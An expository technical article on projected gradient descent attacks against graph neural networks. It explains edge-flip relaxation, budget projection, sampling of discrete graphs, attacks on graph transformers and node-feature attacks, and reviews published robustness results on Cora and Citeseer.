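# Projected gradient descent attacks on graph neural networks: changing edges and features, and measuring the effect

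## The attack on images and what changes when the input is a graph

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack searches for a small change to a model's input that damages the model's output as much as possible. The attacker uses the model's gradients to choose the direction of the change and sets its maximum size in advance. Researchers built the method for image classifiers and use it mainly to measure how robust a model is. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) adapted it to graph neural networks (GNNs) in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. A GNN takes in a network of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, and computes a vector for each item by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. The graph attack keeps the image attack's iterative loop but changes most of the parts inside it.

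### Projected gradient descent on an image

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that a change too slight for a person to see could alter a network's prediction. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the usual definition, an image that the model misclassifies even though a person cannot tell it from an original that the model classifies correctly. Random noise rarely causes such an error, even when it is much larger than the adversarial change. An attacker therefore has to search for the change by increasing a quantity called the attack loss.

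The loss is usually cross-entropy. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

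PGD in its present form goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who put training and attack into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its true class, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the cross-entropy and $S$ the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. The inner maximisation is the attack on a given model. The outer minimisation is training that model to withstand the attack. PGD is a method for the inner part, and it repeats one update:

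$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the same calculation that training relies on, delivers all of these numbers in one pass. The sign function keeps only +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by exactly the step size $\alpha$ in whichever direction increases the loss. (The word "descent" in the name is a leftover from writing the same thing as minimisation of the negated loss.)

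*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why an attack can ignore the size of the gradient and use only its sign. If the only limit is on how far any single pixel may move, moving one pixel does not reduce how far the others can move, and a roughly linear function grows most when every pixel moves the full distance. The small moves also add up. Shifting each of the 3,072 values of a small colour image by 0.01, with weights of average size 0.1, changes a linear score by about 3. The paper's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the maximum size, which requires little computation but relies on the gradient at the original image for the whole distance. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each.

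The set $x+S$ is the ball around the image, which contains all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a radius $\varepsilon$. The operator $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. For this ball, projecting means clipping each pixel separately, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) gives a short argument that clipping to the ball and to the valid pixel range is an exact projection. On the CIFAR-10 image set, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$ on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel that began at 100 can range from 92 to 108, so if a step moves it from 107 to 109, the projection returns it to 108. A pixel that began at 252 can rise only to 255, the largest valid value.

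Repeating the step matters because the gradient changes across the loss surface, so a direction that increases the loss at the original image may not do so a few steps later. Kurakin and colleagues already used repeated steps in 2016, starting from the original image, changing pixels by one unit at a time and clipping the result after each step. Mądry and colleagues started instead from a random point in the ball and often reran the attack from other random points, because each run ends at a local maximum and another start may reach a higher one. When they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several images, the maxima lay far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, but conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist.

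More searching still finds more errors. On one of their own classifiers for handwritten digits, 20 starts of 100 steps produced errors on about four more images in a hundred than one start of 40 steps did. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on every dataset, though the ranking of the models compared stayed the same. Current practice allows for this, as in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), whose robustness tests use 20 steps of $0.25\varepsilon$ from three random starts and keep the worst outcome for each image. A PGD result is thus a lower bound on the damage possible inside the ball, because a successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but one may also exist when the attack fails.

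### The graph as an input

The model takes a graph as a pair $(A, X)$. For a graph with $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is $N \times N$, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Each row of $X$ holds one node's features. In Cora, a citation network often used in this literature, the nodes are 2,708 documents, the 5,429 links are citations, and the 1,433 features record the words in each document.

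The two common tasks are node classification and graph classification. In node classification, the model receives one large graph with labels for a few nodes and predicts the classes of the others. In the Cora dataset, for example, each node belongs to one of seven classes. In graph classification, each input is a separate graph, such as a molecule, and the model predicts one class for the whole graph.

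The usual test model is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer of it is

$$H = \sigma(\hat{A} X W), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

$W$ is a table of trained weights that turns each node's features into a new set of features. $\hat{A}$ then mixes the nodes. The identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so that a node keeps its own features in the mix. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of links plus one. Multiplied out, the weight of node $j$ in the mix for a neighbouring node $i$ is $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of links. For a node with three links, a neighbour with one link gets a weight of 0.35 and a neighbour with 99 links gets 0.05. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $H$ has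 one row per node, the node's representation. (How far these rows move under an attack is itself a measure of sensitivity, the representation shift.)

Kipf and Welling stack two such layers, and the second takes $H$ as its input instead of $X$. In the last layer, a softmax function replaces $\sigma$ and converts each node's final scores into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy summed over the labelled nodes. Because each layer reaches one link further, a node's prediction depends on every node up to two links away.

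### What the attacker changes, knows and aims at

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained model. A poisoning attack changes the data on which a model will be trained, which is harder because each candidate graph leads to different weights, so the maximisation has to include a training run. The two are easy to separate for images but harder to separate for a citation network, because the model trains on the same graph that contains the nodes it will later classify. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), whose Nettack was among the first attacks on GNNs, concluded in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that evasion is unrealistic in this setting and that a proper test retrains the model on the changed graph. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) nevertheless keep the weights fixed in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. This seems the cleaner way to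 measure how sensitive one particular model is, since retraining produces a different model.

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which normally requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights and the labels. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate on the labelled data, run PGD on it, and use the resulting changes against the real model, the victim. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, classifies this as a grey-box attack, as opposed to a black-box attack, in which the attacker also lacks the labels. The method works only to the extent that changes that harm the surrogate also harm the victim, which they often do for both graphs and images.

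Researchers disagree about whether to test a model with white-box attacks or with attacks transferred from a surrogate. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, call the white-box assumption strong and often unrealistic, and use surrogates in their comparison. Geisler and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that a model's owner has the weights and wants to know the worst case. White-box attacks are the better choice for measuring sensitivity, since a transferred attack may fail only because the surrogate was unlike the victim.

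The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues gives a current idea of scale and compares evasion with poisoning. They let PGD make one change per target node, computed on a surrogate, against a GCN that had classified all the targets correctly. On Cora, the GCN then misclassified 29.3% of the targets under evasion and 31.7% under poisoning, where it was retrained on the changed graph. On Citeseer, another citation network, it misclassified 25.5% and 30.8%. The extra errors after retraining may not all come from the attack, because a retrained model can classify borderline nodes differently from the original. A fifth of the targets were the nodes that the GCN had classified correctly by the smallest margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class.

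Those were local attacks, each aimed at the prediction for one node. A global attack aims at the predictions for many nodes at once under a single budget, the largest total change the attacker may make. An image attack resembles a local attack because each image has its own ball, so changing one image doesn't reduce how much the attacker may change the next. Graph papers often call a local attack "targeted", but in work on images that word usually means steering the model towards one chosen wrong class.

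### Four difficulties

Edges are discrete, but the GCN formula accepts any number as an entry of $A$, and backpropagation returns a gradient for every entry, including the zeros that stand for missing edges. A PGD step could therefore add 0.02 of a citation, which a citation graph cannot contain. Rounding after every step does not help, because 0.02 rounds to 0 and the graph never changes. The gradient also describes the effect of a very small change, whereas an edge flip (adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one) changes an entry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Zügner and colleagues judged gradient methods unsuited to graphs for this reason. Xu and colleagues addressed the problem by letting each flip take any value from 0 to 1 during the search (a relaxation) and returning to whole edges at the end. Features that are either present or absent raise the same problem, while continuous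 features largely avoid it.

The number of possible flips also grows with the square of the number of nodes, because an attacker can flip any of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes in an undirected graph. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs, of which fewer than 0.2% are existing links, so nearly all possible flips add a link. There are about $5 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose five flips in Cora. Pubmed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, has seven times as many nodes as Cora and 53 times as many pairs, about 194 million. According to Geisler and colleagues, an attack that stores the full matrix for Pubmed needs around 20 GB of memory, even though Pubmed is small for a real network.

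One flip in a graph can affect many nodes, whereas altering one photograph has no effect on how a trained classifier labels another. In a GCN, a new link between two nodes raises the link count of both, which rescales the weight of every other link that either of them has. With two layers, the disturbance can reach every node within two links of either end. A local attacker therefore has more options, because the changes need not touch the target. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for an account he doesn't control. The spread also makes a global attack's total effect harder to work out, since a flip that causes an error at one node can undo an error at another.

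Finally, graphs have no agreed measure of a barely noticeable change. In images, the limit on each pixel only approximates what people notice, and Mądry and colleagues say they would like better measures, but anyone can check the result by looking at the picture. Nobody can look at a network of 2,708 documents and see that someone has rewired it. Most researchers count the flips. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) object in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that most nodes in real graphs have few links, so a number of flips that is tiny for the whole graph can be very large for a single node. A document in Cora has four links on average, and deleting four links from such a document cuts it off from all its neighbours. Its most plausible class may then have changed, and if so, a model that changes its prediction has not made an error.

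## Attacking the edges: relaxation, gradient step, projection and sampling

The edge attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2019 represents every possible edge flip as a number between 0 and 1. It takes gradient steps to raise the attack loss, projects the numbers back within the budget after each step, and randomly samples whole flips at the end. The GNN's weights stay fixed, so the basic version is an evasion attack. Many later attacks on edges reuse these steps.

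### Writing the changed graph as a list of flips

A matrix $S$, the same size as the adjacency matrix $A$, records the attacker's choices. It has a 1 for each pair of nodes whose edge the attacker flips and a 0 elsewhere. The changed graph is then

$$A' = A + C \circ S, \qquad C = \bar{A} - A, \qquad \bar{A} = \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - I - A$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is a matrix of ones, so $\bar{A}$ has a 1 wherever two different nodes have no link. $C$ is therefore +1 for every missing edge, −1 for every existing edge and 0 on the diagonal, which prevents a node from gaining a link to itself. The circle denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Where $S$ is 1, the formula adds the edge if it is missing and deletes it if it exists, so each pair of nodes needs only one variable.

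In an undirected graph $S$ is symmetric, and half of it is redundant. Xu and colleagues keep only the $n = N(N-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal, one for each pair of nodes, and write them as a vector $s$. With a budget of $\Delta$ flips, the attack is the problem

$$\max_{s \in \{0,1\}^n} L(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i \le \Delta$$

where $L(s)$ is the attack loss on the changed graph, summed over the nodes. (Xu and colleagues write it as minimisation of the negated loss, which has the same solution.) They tried cross-entropy and a loss based on the margin. To attack only chosen nodes, they restrict the flips to edges of those nodes by fixing the other variables at 0.

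### Fractional flips and the gradient step

The relaxation lets each $s_i$ take any value from 0 to 1 and still limits their sum to the budget. With $s_i = 0.3$, a missing edge gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge keeps a weight of 0.7. An unmodified GCN can process these weights. A budget of 2 now allows two whole flips, twenty flips of 0.1, or any other combination that sums to at most 2.

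Each iteration takes a gradient step and then a projection:

$$a^{(t)} = s^{(t-1)} + \eta_t \nabla L(s^{(t-1)}), \qquad s^{(t)} = \Pi\big(a^{(t)}\big)$$

The vector $a^{(t)}$ is the result of the gradient step before projection, $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. For an existing edge, the −1 in $C$ reverses the sign of the gradient. If strengthening the edge would raise the loss, deleting it would lower the loss, so the gradient for that flip is negative. A flip variable that starts at 0 and has a negative gradient moves below 0, and the projection usually returns it to 0.

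The image attack uses only the sign of the gradient because each pixel has its own limit. The edge attack also uses the gradient's size to rank the flips, because they all share one budget. Taking a step of equal size for every flip would lose this ranking.

Xu and colleagues ran 200 iterations with $\eta_t = 200/\sqrt{t}$, which falls from 200 at the first iteration to about 14 at the last. The open-source graph attack library greatx starts from $s = 0$ and uses the same decay, but multiplies the step size by the budget. Geisler and colleagues also scale the step size with the budget, so that a tester can change the budget without searching for a new step size.

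Repeating the gradient step matters because edges interact. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) points out that in a two-layer GNN the state of one edge influences the gradient on another edge that shares a node with it. A flip that would do harm in the original graph may therefore do little once the attack has raised the value of a neighbouring flip, and PGD can then lower the first flip's value again. A greedy attack instead makes the flip with the largest gradient, recomputes the gradients and repeats. Geisler and colleagues found that their greedy version rarely reversed a flip it had made.

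Xu and colleagues' PGD attack keeps fractional values until the search is over, although *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) describes standard PGD as rounding to whole edges at every step. The alternative in *Attack by Unlearning* lets each search variable be any real number and uses a sigmoid function to convert it to a value between 0 and 1. Small updates can then accumulate, and a single hard projection at the end enforces whole edges and the budget.

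### Projecting onto the budget

After a gradient step, some entries of $a$ may lie below 0 or above 1, and their sum may exceed the budget. The projection finds the allowed vector nearest to $a$:

$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^n} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (s_i - a_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i \le \Delta$$

Without the budget, each entry would be a separate problem and the answer would be to clip it to the range from 0 to 1. The budget ties the entries together. A Lagrangian unties them by replacing the limit on the sum with a price $\mu \ge 0$ for each unit of budget:

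$$\sum_i \Big[\tfrac{1}{2}(s_i - a_i)^2 + \mu s_i\Big] - \mu\Delta$$

For a fixed price, every bracket contains only one $s_i$, so one can minimise the brackets separately. The derivative of a bracket is $s_i - a_i + \mu$, which equals zero at $s_i = a_i - \mu$. If that value lies outside the range from 0 to 1, the best allowed value is the nearer end of the range, because the bracket is a parabola and rises steadily on both sides of its minimum. The solution for a given price is therefore

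$$s_i = \mathrm{clip}(a_i - \mu,\, 0,\, 1)$$

The optimality conditions determine the multiplier $\mu$. They require that the sum stay within the budget and that $\mu\,(\sum_i s_i - \Delta) = 0$, so either $\mu = 0$ or the vector uses the whole budget. If plain clipping already fits the budget, $\mu = 0$ and the clipped vector is the answer. Otherwise, $\mu$ is the positive number at which the clipped entries of $a - \mu$ add up to $\Delta$. Because the problem is convex, a vector that meets these conditions is the nearest point.

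No formula gives $\mu$ directly, because which entries are clipped depends on $\mu$. But the sum never rises as $\mu$ increases, so bisection can find the solution. It lies between $\mu = \min(a) - 1$, where every entry is 1 and the sum is largest, and $\mu = \max(a)$, where every entry is 0 and the sum is smallest. The search tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the solution, and repeats. Reaching an error of $\xi$ takes about $\log_2(\text{range}/\xi)$ halvings, so a range of 2.3 and an error of 0.00001 require 18.

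With five candidate flips, $a = (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, -0.1, 1.2)$, and a budget of 2, clipping gives $(0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 1)$, which sums to 2.9 and exceeds the budget. Bisection between 0 and 1.2 first tries $\mu = 0.6$, where the sum is 0.9, then 0.3, where it is 1.9, then 0.15, where it is 2.45. It then converges to a value between the last two. Near the solution only the fourth entry is clipped, so the other four sum to $3.1 - 4\mu$. Setting this to 2 gives $\mu = 0.275$.

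| Flip | After the gradient step | Clipped only | Minus 0.275 | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Sum | | 2.9 | | 2.0 |

The projection has to subtract the common amount from the original entries and clip afterwards. Clipping first would lower the fifth flip from 1 instead of 1.2 and give a vector further from $a$. Scaling the clipped vector by 2/2.9 would also meet the budget, but at a distance of 0.63 from $a$ instead of 0.56. Scaling would also leave every positive flip positive, whereas subtracting a common amount sets the weakest to zero and concentrates the budget on the others. If the third flip had been 0.2 after the gradient step, the projection would have set it to zero.

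### Drawing a whole graph

The search produces fractional values, but the attacker must either flip an edge or leave it unchanged. Xu and colleagues treat each $s_i$ as the probability of flipping the edge for that pair of nodes, and sample each flip independently. They draw 20 sets of flips, reject any with more than $\Delta$ flips, and keep the remaining set that does the most damage, which in their experiments meant the highest misclassification rate.

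The budget thus holds only on average during the search, as *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) notes for a later version of the attack. In the example, the expected number of flips is exactly 2, but single draws vary:

| Flips in the draw | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 or 4 | 25% |

About 75% of draws stay within the budget, and roughly a third of those leave some of it unused. The most likely draw contains the first and fifth flips and occurs 34% of the time. On a large graph, the share of draws within the budget is closer to half, but it does not fall below half when the probabilities sum to a whole-number budget. The chance that all 20 draws exceed the budget is then below one in a million.

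Later attacks changed this last step. Researchers who tested defended GNNs took 100 draws, all within the budget. If 2% of valid draws contain a particularly harmful combination, 20 valid draws have a 33% chance of finding one, and 100 have an 87% chance. Each draw requires one run of the model without backpropagation, so even 100 draws take less computation than 200 gradient steps. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) attacked the explanations that software gives for a GNN's predictions, with budgets of at most 15 flips. It allowed up to 2,000 draws because the result also had to contain at least five flips.

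Geisler and colleagues use the $\Delta$ largest entries as the first candidate and draw the others at random. In the example, this candidate is again the first and fifth flips. It always respects the budget, so the attack always returns a result, and they report that it also makes the attack stronger. They mention that it may introduce a bias. Ranking selects flips that have high values individually, whereas a random draw sometimes includes a lower-ranked flip that works well with the others. Since they keep the best of all candidates, including the ranked one only means one fewer random draw.

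Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, avoid rejection by drawing exactly $\Delta$ flips without replacement, choosing flips with larger scores more often. They too repeat the draw and keep the best outcome. Every candidate uses the full budget, and the same scores work for any budget, so the attacker can test budgets of 1% and 5% of edges after one search.

### What the fractions can hide

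The search raises the loss on a graph with fractional edges, which the attacker cannot submit as an input. The relaxation gap is the difference between that loss and the loss on the discrete graph sampled from the fractional one.

Part of the gap arises because the model responds differently to fractional links than to whole ones. Suppose a node has three links and the search gives 100 possible new links a value of 0.01 each. In the fractional graph, the node has a link count of 4 and receives a small contribution from each of 100 other nodes. A random draw adds no links with a probability of 37%, exactly one with a probability of 37%, and two or more otherwise, and each added link has full weight. Liu and colleagues warn that a dense fractional graph can make the representations of different nodes too similar, so they draw a sparse graph at every iteration before computing the gradient.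 Theirs is a poisoning attack that uses a surrogate model, but the difficulty is the same.

Li and colleagues justify the relaxation by treating the values as independent probabilities and maximising the expected loss over random draws. Their algorithm, like that of Xu and colleagues, instead evaluates the loss on the fractional graph. This equals the expected loss when the loss is linear in each flip when the others are held fixed. A GCN's loss is not linear in this way, because the GCN divides by the square roots of link counts and sets negative values to zero between its layers.

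Even a loss that meets the condition can have a best fractional point that rounds badly. Imagine three possible flips, a budget of 1 and the loss

$$L(s) = 4 s_1 s_2 + 0.9\, s_3$$

The first two flips do damage only in combination, while the third does damage by itself. The best fractional point is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, with a loss of 1. Drawing both of the first two flips would exceed the budget, and drawing one or neither gives a loss of 0. The best integer solution is the third flip, with a loss of 0.9, but it is never drawn because its probability is zero. Neither drawing more samples nor taking the largest entry fixes this.

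How often such cases occur in real graphs has to be measured. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the relaxation error, which a tester can do by comparing the loss before and after the final draw. A large drop suggests that a different rounding method or another run might produce a stronger attack. Even if the drop is small, a stronger attack may still exist, since the search may have stopped at a poor local maximum. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), which adapts the relaxation and projection to another measure of damage, notes that the objective need not be convex, the case in which gradient methods work best. It nevertheless reports that a local optimum can give effective attacks when the attacker changes few edges.

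The gap weakens an attack but does not invalidate its result. The tester measures the final errors on a whole graph with the original model, so the result is still a lower bound on the possible damage.

### Models that do not accept fractional edges

The relaxation works directly on a GCN because the GCN's output changes smoothly with the entries of $A$. Geisler and colleagues state that, in general, the victim model must be at least approximately differentiable, and graph transformers often aren't. Attention lets every node in a graph transformer draw on every other node, with weights computed from the nodes' representations. The model uses the edges in other ways, such as looking up a learned value for each possible number of links in a table, which has entries for 3 and 4 links but none for 3.4.

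In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) replace such parts with continuous versions during the attack. They require the altered model to match the original's output on every whole graph, to have an output that changes continuously between whole graphs with a gradient almost everywhere, and to need little more computation. They developed these versions for five models.

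GRIT needs no change beyond allowing fractional entries in $A$. It describes the graph by the probabilities that a random walk leads from one node to another, and these vary smoothly with the edge weights.

Graphormer needs two changes to handle fractional edges. Its table of link counts is easy to extend, because a node with 3.4 links can receive 60% of the entry for 3 and 40% of the entry for 4. Graphormer also adjusts attention according to the number of links on the shortest path between two nodes, which is harder to make fractional. Foth and colleagues give an edge of weight $w$ a length of $1/w$ and interpolate between its entries for whole distances. If two nodes are three links apart, a direct edge of weight 0.1 has length 10 and doesn't change the distance. At a weight of 0.4, the edge has length 2.5, so the model uses the average of the entries for 2 and 3. At a weight of 1, the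 distance is 1, as with an ordinary edge.

SAN calculates attention separately for linked and unlinked pairs, so a flip moves a pair abruptly from one calculation to the other. The fix includes every pair in both calculations. Before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1, it multiplies each pair's share by the edge's weight $p$ in the linked calculation and by $1-p$ in the unlinked one, which is the same as adding $\log p$ or $\log(1-p)$ to the attention score. An edge with $p=1$ still contributes fully to the linked calculation and nothing to the unlinked one. The same fix works for Polynormer, whose local layers attend only to neighbours. GPS combines attention with a component that passes messages along edges, and in that component Foth and colleagues multiply each neighbour's contribution by the edge weight.

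SAN and GPS also describe each node's position by eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the graph. The gradients of these eigenvectors are poorly behaved because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, repeated eigenvalues leave the choice of eigenvectors open, and closely spaced eigenvalues make the gradient unstable. Foth and colleagues therefore use a first-order approximation to estimate the changed graph's eigenvectors from those of the original graph, instead of differentiating through the exact calculation.

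Foth and colleagues ran the resulting attacks for 125 steps with 20 draws, using a version of PGD that samples blocks of possible edges to save memory. On Reddit Threads, where the task is to classify small graphs of who replied to whom, attacking the altered models directly did much more damage than transferring edge flips computed on a GCN. A random search with the same number of model evaluations achieved little, which is good evidence that the continuous versions supply useful gradients. On SAN, however, the transferred attack was stronger than the direct one. They suggest that the eigenvector approximation may add noise or that SAN's loss may be harder to optimise. The approximation cannot be the whole explanation, because GPS also relies on it and the direct attack on GPS worked.

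The exception calls for caution about SAN's other results, because a model with unreliable gradients can appear more robust than it is. In tests on news-sharing graphs, where the attacker could attach extra users, SAN was surprisingly robust while several other transformers lost much of their accuracy. Foth and colleagues took the strongest of nine attacks for each model, so this result does not depend on the direct attack alone, but it may still overstate SAN's robustness.

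### Results on Cora and Citeseer in 2019

Xu and colleagues tested their attack on a GCN, with 140 labelled training nodes on Cora, 120 on Citeseer and 1,000 test nodes on each. They repeated every experiment five times with different splits. The budget was 5% of the number of existing edges, or about 271 flips on Cora. The attack used labels predicted by a separately trained model instead of the test nodes' true labels. This is realistic, since an attacker may not know the true labels, but it probably weakens the attack, because pushing the GCN away from a wrong predicted label can correct an error.

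The experiments compared PGD with three existing attacks. DICE ("delete edges internally, connect externally") is a heuristic that removes links within a group of nodes, here a class, and adds links between groups, without using the model's gradients. Meta-Self, by Zügner and Günnemann, flips one edge at a time, using gradients that account for retraining. The greedy attack is Meta-Self without the retraining, which makes it the fairest comparison for an attack on fixed weights.

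| Attack on the fixed GCN, 5% of edges | Misclassified on Cora | Misclassified on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, margin loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

PGD with cross-entropy caused 98 additional errors per 1,000 test nodes on Cora, compared with 70 for the greedy attack and 7 for DICE. DICE made the same number of changes and followed a sensible rule, so most of the damage came from choosing the particular flips the GCN was sensitive to. PGD's lead over the greedy attack was smaller on Citeseer, at 1.4 points with cross-entropy and 2.5 with the margin loss. The standard deviations over the five repeats were at most 0.5 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of splits.

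Later experiments suggest that PGD's advantage over greedy search is less general. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer, also changing 5% of edges, and varied the loss. With cross-entropy, accuracy was 67.7% after PGD and 68.1% after a greedy attack, a much smaller lead for PGD than Xu and colleagues had found. With a plain margin loss, the greedy attack did better, reducing accuracy to 65.4% compared with 67.0% for PGD. When each method used its best loss, the greedy attack still lowered accuracy by about one percentage point more. PGD's ability to reverse early flips may matter more for other models, since Geisler and colleagues consider the greedy method's slowness to do so a particular handicap against models other than a GCN and in adaptive attacks, which directly target a defence.

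### Attacking a model that retrains

If the model's owner retrains on the changed graph, flips chosen for the old weights may lose some of their effect. Xu and colleagues' second attack includes this response in the search:

$$\max_{s} \; \min_{W} \; L(s, W)$$

The attacker chooses the flips $s$ to raise the loss, and training chooses the weights $W$ to lower it. The algorithm alternates between them. In each round it takes 20 gradient steps on the weights, using the current fractional graph, and then one PGD step on the flips with the same projection as before. At the end it draws a whole graph in the usual way. (Reversing the order of the two operations gives adversarial training, in which the owner prepares the weights for the attack.)

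Against the fixed GCN, this min-max attack was weaker than plain PGD. It raised misclassification to 26.4% on Cora and 34.1% on Citeseer with cross-entropy, and to 26.0% and 34.7% with the margin loss. This is expected because the search optimized the flips for changing weights.

The comparison with Meta-Self on retrained models had a mixed outcome:

| Attack on the retrained GCN, 5% of edges | Misclassified on Cora | Misclassified on Citeseer |
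|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 29.6% | 39.7% |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| Min-max, margin loss | 30.5% | 39.6% |

The min-max attack led by about a point on Cora. On Citeseer it matched Meta-Self with the margin loss and was two points behind with cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues called the evaluation "not quite fair" because the alternating procedure may leave the weights poorly trained and so cause errors unrelated to the flips. They reported no error rate for a GCN retrained this way on the original graph, so the size of that effect is unknown. The figures are higher than those for the fixed model, but they therefore cannot show that retraining makes a GCN more vulnerable.

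A later method, Meta-PGD, deals with the training problem more directly. It keeps the relaxation, the projection and the random draws, but trains the model on the current fractional graph at every iteration and backpropagates through the whole training run. The gradient then includes the effect of each flip on the final weights. Each step therefore takes far more computation. Starting from $s = 0$ can also prevent the search from converging, so it sometimes starts from flips found by an attack on another model. Unlike Meta-Self, Meta-PGD can undo a flip that later turns out to be a poor choice.

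## Attacking node features, alone and together with edges

An attacker who cannot add or delete links may still be able to change what the nodes contain, such as the words of a document or the figures in a customer's profile. A feature attack keeps the adjacency matrix $A$ fixed and searches for a harmful change to the feature matrix $X$. Like the edge attack, it repeats gradient steps and projections. It can change continuous features directly by small amounts, as with pixels. For binary features, such as whether a word is present, it also needs the edge attack's relaxation and random draws. Features that a language model computes from text are continuous, but an attacker cannot change the text itself by an arbitrarily small amount.

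### Continuous features

Let $\delta$ be a matrix of the same size as $X$, with row $\delta_i$ holding the change to node $i$'s features. The search ends on a valid input, so the attacker doesn't need to round the result. The main choice is the limit on $\delta$, which determines the projection and the best form of the step.

One option is to limit how far each feature value may move, as *The Confidence Trap* (2026) suggests. The projection then clips every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and the step uses the sign of the gradient, as in attacks on images. Because each entry has its own limit, applying the rule per node or to the whole matrix gives the same result. The attacker can also set $\varepsilon$ to zero for features they cannot change. *The Confidence Trap* argues that, in a bank's fraud detector, faking transactions is easier than changing a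 user's age.

A Euclidean limit instead caps the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It can apply to each node or to the whole matrix:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{r}{\|\delta_i\|_2}\Big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{R}{\|\delta\|_F}\Big)$$

The per-node projection shortens any row longer than $r$ and leaves the others alone. The whole-matrix projection multiplies all rows by one factor, which depends on the Frobenius norm $\|\delta\|_F$, the length over all entries. *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses the per-node limit. A change of $(0.3, -0.4)$ to one node has length 0.5, so projecting it to a radius of 0.25 halves it to $(0.15, -0.2)$. Clipping each entry at 0.25 would give $(0.25, -0.25)$, which is longer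 than the projected change and points in a different direction.

Under a Euclidean limit, the steepest step follows the gradient, divided by its length so that the step size sets the distance moved. If the limit applies to each node separately, it makes sense to divide each row of the gradient by its own length. Otherwise the features of nodes with small gradients would hardly change, even though their unused budget can't be spent on other nodes.

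Features often have a valid range as well, such as 0 to 1. Clipping handles this together with a maximum change per entry, as for images, but a range combined with a Euclidean limit needs a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$, as the edge budget does. If $a_k$ is a feature's value after the step and $x_k$ its original value, the nearest allowed value is

$$x'_k = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{a_k + \mu x_k}{1 + \mu},\, 0,\, 1\Big)$$

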